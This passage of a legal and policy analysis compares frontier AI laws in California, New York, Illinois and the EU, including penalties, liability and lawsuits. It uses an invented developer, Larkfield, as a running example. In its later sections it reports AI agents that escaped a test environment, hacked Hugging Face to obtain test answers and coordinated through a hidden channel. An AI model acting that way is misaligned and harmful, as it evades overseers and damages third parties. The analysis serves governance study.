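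OpenAI still has a plausible defence. It promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and never expressly commits to publishing a tier for each model. It could also argue that Astra's system card covered loss of control, since it reported tests of whether the model could evade monitoring. On the text alone, the claim that OpenAI had to publish a recognisable assessment of loss of control is much stronger than the claim that it had to publish tiers.

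The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, but the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such duty and lists no particular safeguards for any tier. It commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. If only the newer document is binding, the attorney general could not have penalised OpenAI over Astra for breaking its promise to halt development.

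The attorney general could argue that both documents are binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices. But the company clearly said which document was its SB 53 framework, and a court might hesitate to punish it for also publishing stricter voluntary rules.

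California has since sued OpenAI, but apparently not over the missing tiers. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about incidents involving its models and was continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies. One likely reason is that the older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only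 for a penalty.

### What $1 million means to a frontier developer

The maximum penalty for one violation is small beside the revenue of the companies that might have to pay it. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is

$20 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ $2.3 million per hour

and the company would earn the $1 million in about 26 minutes. Frontier developers have grown quickly since then. At $100 billion a year it would take about five minutes. For the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, with $500 million a year, it would take about 17 and a half hours.

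The cost of complying is the more relevant comparison. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue needs another week to finish the safeguards it promised, and the delay costs it 1% of that week's revenue. It would lose about $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum penalty for releasing the model on time without the safeguards.

The maximum penalty therefore depends on how a court counts violations, a term SB 53 does not define. In the September complaint, a court could count one violation per release, for a maximum of $3 million. It could also count each of the three tiered categories separately for each release, for nine violations and a maximum of $9 million, which is about four hours of revenue at $20 billion a year.

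SB 53 does not provide for daily penalties. Legislatures that want them usually write them into the statute, as Congress did in the Clean Water Act. If each day without a required document nonetheless counted as a new violation, the maximum penalty for 100 days would be $100 million.

A court might also count a misleading statement as a separate violation for each person who received it. California's Supreme Court counted violations of the state's false-advertising law this way in a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen. If a court did the same for a misleading system card, 1,000 readers would bring the maximum penalty under SB 53 to $1 billion. It would probably refuse, because SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the false-advertising law, and because the constitution forbids excessive fines. The penalty in a case like the Midas Project's would likely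 be a few million dollars.

In addition to the fine, a judgment that a company broke its own safety rules could help injured people prove negligence later, and it would be unwelcome to a company preparing to go public. These consequences may well deter a developer more than the fine, but they depend on someone bringing a case and winning it.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its promises but hardly at all for making weak ones, so a company that makes precise promises takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

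xAI's experience shows how a precise promise can backfire. In August 2025, before SB 53 existed, the company published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because the rule contained a number. Had the framework only promised "appropriate attention to honesty", there would have been nothing to compare the score with.

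Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stay in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's document for regulators is similarly noncommittal, stating that the company adopts safeguards "as appropriate" and "may" consult outside experts. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, but a company that did so in its legal framework would be easier to sue.

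A more charitable explanation for keeping two documents is that companies might write fewer experimental rules if breaking any of them carried a penalty. OpenAI writes that the Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and may go beyond what the law requires. A developer could still face a penalty for claiming to follow its voluntary policy when it was not, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything it says about managing catastrophic risk.

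Defenders of SB 53 think its flexibility is worth the vagueness. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the results, and lets the government check. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

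This is a good argument against having written detailed thresholds into law in 2025, when developers themselves could not reliably say whether a model had crossed one. It is a weaker defence of SB 53 as it stands, because the act gives the emergency office no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. In both Midas Project complaints, outsiders had to rely on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

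Private expert bodies could also write the standards, instead of legislators or developers. Gallagher points to accounting, where an expert private body, rather than the company being audited, writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such institution exists yet, but it could produce precise standards without requiring lawmakers to predict how the technology will develop.

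### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than SB 53 but is now close to it. The original text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers then repealed and replaced that text through an amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* now caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework.

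Because New York sets a higher limit for repeated violations, its maximum penalty would be $7 million if each of OpenAI's three releases counted as a violation, compared with $3 million in California. But a court might hold that a violation is "subsequent" only if the company had already been caught violating the law, in which case the two states' limits would be the same for a first lawsuit.

New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are also exempt from public records law, and that the computing and revenue thresholds match those in SB 53. Large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week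 later its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes the act as modelled on the California and New York laws. The act starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

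The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reported that independent third parties must examine developers' safety practices. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. The Midas Project could not determine whether OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control, but an auditor with access to the company's records could have.

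An audit would be less effective against vague promises. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to meet. A yearly audit also comes too late to stop a release, though the prospect of one may make a company more careful about what it puts on the record.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on August 21, 2026 to make it stricter. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request came a month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that fell outside the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity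 throughout a model's development.

The company proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model taking over OpenAI's own systems without affecting anyone else's, which could be an equally important warning that the company was losing control.

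OpenAI had already asked Congress in June to adopt a federal framework that would write the main state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into national law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI called this "reverse federalism".

California legislators went considerably further on December 7. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out a bill, AB 1, that would change SB 53 in several ways:

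- Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition would include loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026.
- They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers.
- A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

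The last change would close the gap for rich start-ups with little revenue. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems.

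AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 gives the state no such power. Under AB 1, a developer could therefore be required to stop even if it had not promised to.

A second bill, SB 27, would let the same office limit how much computing power developers devote to frontier research, delay their internal use of models that automate AI research, and set a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, and independent reviewers would check them. Mowshowitz endorses this bill too, but acknowledges that it could slow progress substantially and expects some very good objections to its main provisions. Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is sponsoring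 both bills and evidently thinks SB 53 needs strengthening.

Congress could override much of this. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it as written, it would probably suspend SB 53 and any amendments, while general laws like the ones Bonta used in November would be more likely to survive.

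## The European Union's rules on unacceptable risk and who must manage it

California holds a developer to whatever it has promised. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of powerful models to reduce the most serious risks, even if they promise very little in their own frameworks. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a model off the market. But under the EU's rules, each developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable.

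### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold, so it also covers a well-funded start-up with few customers.

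CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says these developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and the buildings that house them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

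A company cannot tell from a duty to reduce risk when it has done enough. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's chapter on systemic risk and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter for about five to 15 companies and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

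### From risk tiers to a decision

A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. For each systemic risk, the framework sets tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier requires and explains why a model that meets the framework's criteria is acceptably safe.

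The company then assesses each model against those criteria, with a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers might bypass. If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. If it is not, or soon will not be, the company must reduce the risk before proceeding. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This applies to development and internal use as well as sale.

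The Code would have given OpenAI a clearer rule for Astra than its own Preparedness Framework did. Under the Code, OpenAI could continue the work that met its new security standard, provided it judged the remaining risk acceptable and could justify that judgment to the AI Office, because the Code does not require a halt at any particular tier.

The Code is stricter about the tiers themselves. Every signatory must set them for four named risks, the same four as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and may use other criteria only for additional risks. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four. It calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. Monitoring may work better, but it does not meet the Code's requirement for tiers. OpenAI describes the published framework as a summary of its EU framework,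 so the full version could contain more.

### Wren reaches a tier without adequate safeguards

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) offers a sample cyber tier. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the model against theft by most malicious attackers and check customers' identities before they use its advanced hacking abilities. METR cautions that these safeguards may not be sufficient.

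Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, has signed the Code, adopted this tier, and also promised to monitor customers. In March its model Wren solves 45% of the eight-hour challenges. That is below the threshold, but Larkfield has set a safety margin of ten percentage points in case its testers have missed some of Wren's ability. Wren therefore counts as reaching the tier.

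In May the monitoring still does not work. Under the Code, Larkfield must keep Wren off the market or restrict it, for example to a few vetted customers whose work Larkfield's staff can check by hand. It must finish the safeguards and reassess the risk before selling Wren more widely. It must also send the AI Office a report on Wren before the model goes on the market, including why the risk is acceptable.

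If Larkfield sells Wren to anyone with a credit card anyway, it has broken the Code, and probably the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk. That duty does not depend on what Larkfield promised, so a vaguer framework would not have excused the sale. It would have made the case harder to prove, because the Commission would have had to show that the safeguards were inadequate for a model like Wren instead of pointing to a broken promise.

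When the gang shuts down the hospital network in July, Larkfield has to report it quickly. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a death. California's law might not require Larkfield to report the same deaths.

### Who is responsible inside the company

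The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can be confident of meeting the requirement if it fills them as follows:

| Role | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | Supervises how the company manages risk |
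| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Manage the risks their work creates and respond to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Helps the owners and checks on them |
| Assurance | Internal auditors or outside reviewers | Tell the board whether the system is adequate |

The separation between the second and third roles is the most useful part. Under the Code, a chief executive can still decide whether safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI's does, but someone senior who does not also have a product to ship should monitor the risk.

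OpenAI's arrangement shows how a company can comply on paper with the EU's rules on who manages risk without transferring much decision-making power. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. The Irish directors receive material changes to the framework, but staff in the United States develop the models and decide on their release. Whether the Irish board could stop a release depends on what information it gets and whether it would refuse to sell a model in Europe that its parent had already approved.

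None of these people faces a fine under the Code or the Act's rules for model developers, because any fine falls on the company. British regulators, by contrast, can punish senior bank managers personally.

### Companies that have not signed

Companies that don't sign the voluntary Code must still comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must assess and reduce systemic risk, and it faces the same maximum fine as a company that signed.

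Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act. A signatory can point to the Code, which CSET says brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its methods with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the Act, but it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

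### How large a fine could be

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The infringement must be intentional or negligent. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it false information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order.

Gallagher's figure for Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, nearly $20 billion a year, gives a maximum of about

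3% × $20 billion = $600 million

or 600 times what California can charge for one violation. The actual maximum would depend on turnover in the financial year before the fine. Anthropic was growing so fast that a fine in 2026, based on its 2025 accounts, would have a lower limit, and a fine in 2027 probably a much higher one.

For a company with annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. For a smaller company, the maximum is €15 million, even if it is a start-up with no revenue.

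A fine this large can justify delaying a release. Under the AI Act, the company in the earlier example would do better to accept the $3.8 million cost of a week's delay if it saw even a 1% chance of the full $600 million fine.

A dispute over whose turnover counts is quite possible. The Act refers to the provider's turnover, and OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider. In competition cases, EU courts usually look at the whole corporate group, and the Commission would presumably argue for the same here. If it lost, the maximum fine could be far smaller.

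### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk. On September 11 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026, in German). A recall would hurt most developers far more than a fine, though it would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

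So far the Commission has mostly requested information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mätzler writes that developers with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions, and that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the first requests to September 1 and reports more than 30 recipients.

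OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The European Commission also convened its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, and it has not announced a fine against either company.

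A serious legal objection to a case over these incidents is that the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. The Commission could reasonably reply by pointing to the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, start a model's lifecycle at "the start of the large pre-training run". The exemption is also weaker for a model already on sale.

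If the companies are right, the Act would not apply to Wren in March, and the Code's rule about development would be only a promise. Larkfield could run an unreleased model with poor containment, and the Commission could act only once the model was for sale. The Act would then not cover the kind of danger that OpenAI's Critical threshold is partly meant to address.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. The underlying duty already applied, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if poor safeguards had continued into August, or if a company had given false answers to its questions.

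The AI Office is also short of people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100.

### Compensation for victims

Fines under the AI Act go to the EU's budget, so the families of the patients who died would have to sue for compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier when they were based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault and link the system's behaviour to their injury. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because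 it expected no agreement, and did so that October. Each country's law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. EU countries must apply it to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. Astra went on sale in September, so it falls under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software on its own was a product. A later model, or perhaps a substantial modification of Astra, would fall under the new directive.

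If Wren falls under the new directive, the families must prove that it was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Larkfield would argue that a model is not defective just because criminals misuse it, any more than a crowbar is. The families could answer that people may expect a company to monitor a tool that breaks into hospitals, and that Larkfield itself had treated monitoring as necessary. If they established a defect, the gang's part in the attack would not reduce what Larkfield owed the families.

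The rules on evidence would help the families considerably. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order Larkfield to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and monitoring logs, while protecting trade secrets. If Larkfield refuses, the court must presume that Wren was defective. The same presumption applies if Wren violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The Code is voluntary, so it would not count, but the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk might. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the families need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Larkfield can rebut each of these presumptions.

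The directive covers little of the loss that a catastrophe would cause beyond deaths and injuries. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital could not recover the cost of its ruined systems. The directive also excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. Suppose an attack kills 60 people, whose families are owed €1 million each, and costs businesses €3 billion. The directive would cover €60 million, about 2% of the total. The businesses would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law.

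Larkfield could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released Wren, unless the country concerned has excluded this defence. The defence could matter for a model with abilities that no existing test would reveal, but it would not help a company that knew its monitoring was broken.

The directive sets no upper limit on compensation. The 1985 rules let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €70 million or more, and the directive removed that option. But it does not require developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund, so if Larkfield went bankrupt, the families could win their case and receive very little.

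## Lawsuits over OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Neither California nor the European Commission has yet penalised a frontier developer under its AI law. When OpenAI lost control of its own AI agents in the summer of 2026, the people who sued relied mainly on older laws about hacking, unfair business practices and public nuisance. (An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction.)

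In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when about 700 agents left the test environment, which should have kept them off the internet. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and the company found no effect on its other customer-facing services.

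The damage was small. But by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

### Why SB 53 required no report

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. This fits the act's wording, since three of its four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

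The fourth kind, deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk, does not require harm and comes closer to covering the attack. The agents had communicated through a hidden channel. The act makes an exception for tests that provoke deception, but it probably would not apply because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The officials' position therefore seems to depend on whether the attack materially increased catastrophic risk. Their reading is reasonable, though a bolder regulator could have argued that hundreds of agents attacking another company unnoticed showed that kind of risk.

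The European rules applied more broadly. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the rules do not require an independent investigation. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

### A hacking claim from a plaintiff that nobody hacked

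On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. According to CNBC, this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

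LASST mainly alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's anti-hacking law. The section forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced malicious code.

Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue, which here would mean Hugging Face or perhaps its customers. LASST is neither, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons why it had not acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

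### Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly"

Section 502 does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, and there is no sign that anyone did. The Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that make an act an offence. LASST therefore has to prove that OpenAI knew its agents were entering other people's computers without permission, or that the law should treat the company as if it did.

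In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) describes two versions of this argument. One is that the agents themselves acted knowingly, and the other is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

METR's report on the incident contains striking evidence for the first version: some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had written that while hacking a competitor for the company's benefit, a court could well attribute the knowledge to the employer. But software is not a legal person, and American agency law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a court would probably look for a human who knew about the conduct.

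In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case about cryptocurrency trades made by software, Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known. But that program followed fixed rules, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote out the steps its agents took.

The second version depends on what OpenAI's staff knew when they restarted the tests in July. According to LASST's complaint, agents had reached the internet by May 26. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. If staff shut the system down because they had realised that agents were using it to reach the internet, they restarted the tests knowing what the agents were likely to do. Section 502 covers access to any computer, so it might not matter that staff did not know which company the agents would target next. If staff had only noticed a security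 fault, the dates are much weaker evidence that they knew the risk. Internal messages from that week could show why they shut the system down, and LASST can demand those messages if the case survives OpenAI's first objections.

Willful blindness is also hard to prove. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning the truth. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. California courts do not have to adopt this definition, but under a similar one, a company might be willfully blind if it ignored warnings, though not if it missed them.

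Courts also have a reason to read "knowing" narrowly. Section 502 creates crimes as well as grounds for a civil suit. If weak containment counted as "knowing" access, the engineers who ran the test could in principle face prosecution. Unless the July evidence is damning, this looks like the weakest part of LASST's case.

### The law against blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it bars the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

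The rule prevents a developer from arguing that it is less responsible the more independently its agents acted. But it does not create a new ground for suing, so LASST must still prove each part of its claim, including knowledge. OpenAI can still argue that none of its staff knew about the attack, because it would then be denying that it violated section 502 rather than blaming the agents. It can also dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

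The section would matter more in a case that did not depend on knowledge. Suppose Wren, a model made by the fictional company Larkfield, had escaped from a test and shut down the hospital network by itself. The patients' families could sue Larkfield for failing to take enough care to contain Wren, and Larkfield could not defend itself by arguing that Wren had picked its own target.

The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. A court might therefore decide that the section does not apply to this case.

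### Whether LASST can sue at all

Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Bot Mutiny reported that LASST told the court its employees had taken "dozens of hours" away from other projects to explain the attack to officials, advocacy groups and ordinary people, and had given three briefings.

California precedent supports suing over staff time spent responding to a defendant's conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The court required that the practice threaten a mission the organisation already had, and that the time or money spent responding be separate from the costs of the lawsuit.

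LASST's briefings appear to meet the second condition, provided they were not really preparation for the suit. OpenAI's best reply is probably that a group like LASST explains technological dangers anyway, so it diverted no resources. LASST seems more likely to establish standing than to prove knowledge. A federal court would probably have dismissed the suit, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing".

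### What a court could order

The Unfair Competition Law does not give private plaintiffs damages, and LASST seeks none. It wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. The law already forbids this, but under the order OpenAI could also be held in contempt of court for doing it. However, if OpenAI did not act knowingly in July, the order would not have prevented the attack.

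LASST's second theory avoids this problem. LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, which is an unfair practice even if no other law forbids it. It cites a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. For this claim, it may be enough that OpenAI ran hacking tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The facts support this theory better than the first, but the law is less certain because California's appeal courts have used different tests for what counts as "unfair".

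OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

In November four other nonprofits used the same law to sue five companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants, and Whitmer is one of the lawyers. The plaintiffs quote the companies' own warnings against them. Anthropic, for example, had told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Such statements help show that the companies foresaw the danger. But a judge who is willing to order one company to contain its tests may still think that legislators should decide the future of an entire industry.

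### The attorney general's deception claim

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and sued the same two defendants in the same court on November 16. His case is much easier to bring than LASST's, because a public prosecutor can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. His deception and nuisance claims also do not require proof that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face.

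The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

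Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business can be liable for a statement that is likely to deceive people, even if the business believed it. The law is therefore stricter than SB 53, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's best evidence is that Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

OpenAI could argue that its assurances were too general to mislead anyone, or that they described only the safeguards on its released products. The outcome will depend on the exact words, because a specific claim about how the company monitors its tests is easier to prove false than a general statement such as "We take safety seriously."

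### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes the air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself.

The theory is attractive because a court can order the defendant to remove the danger, and the state does not have to identify each victim. California's courts have been fairly receptive to such claims. In 2017 an appeal court there upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over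 opioids and refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of products.

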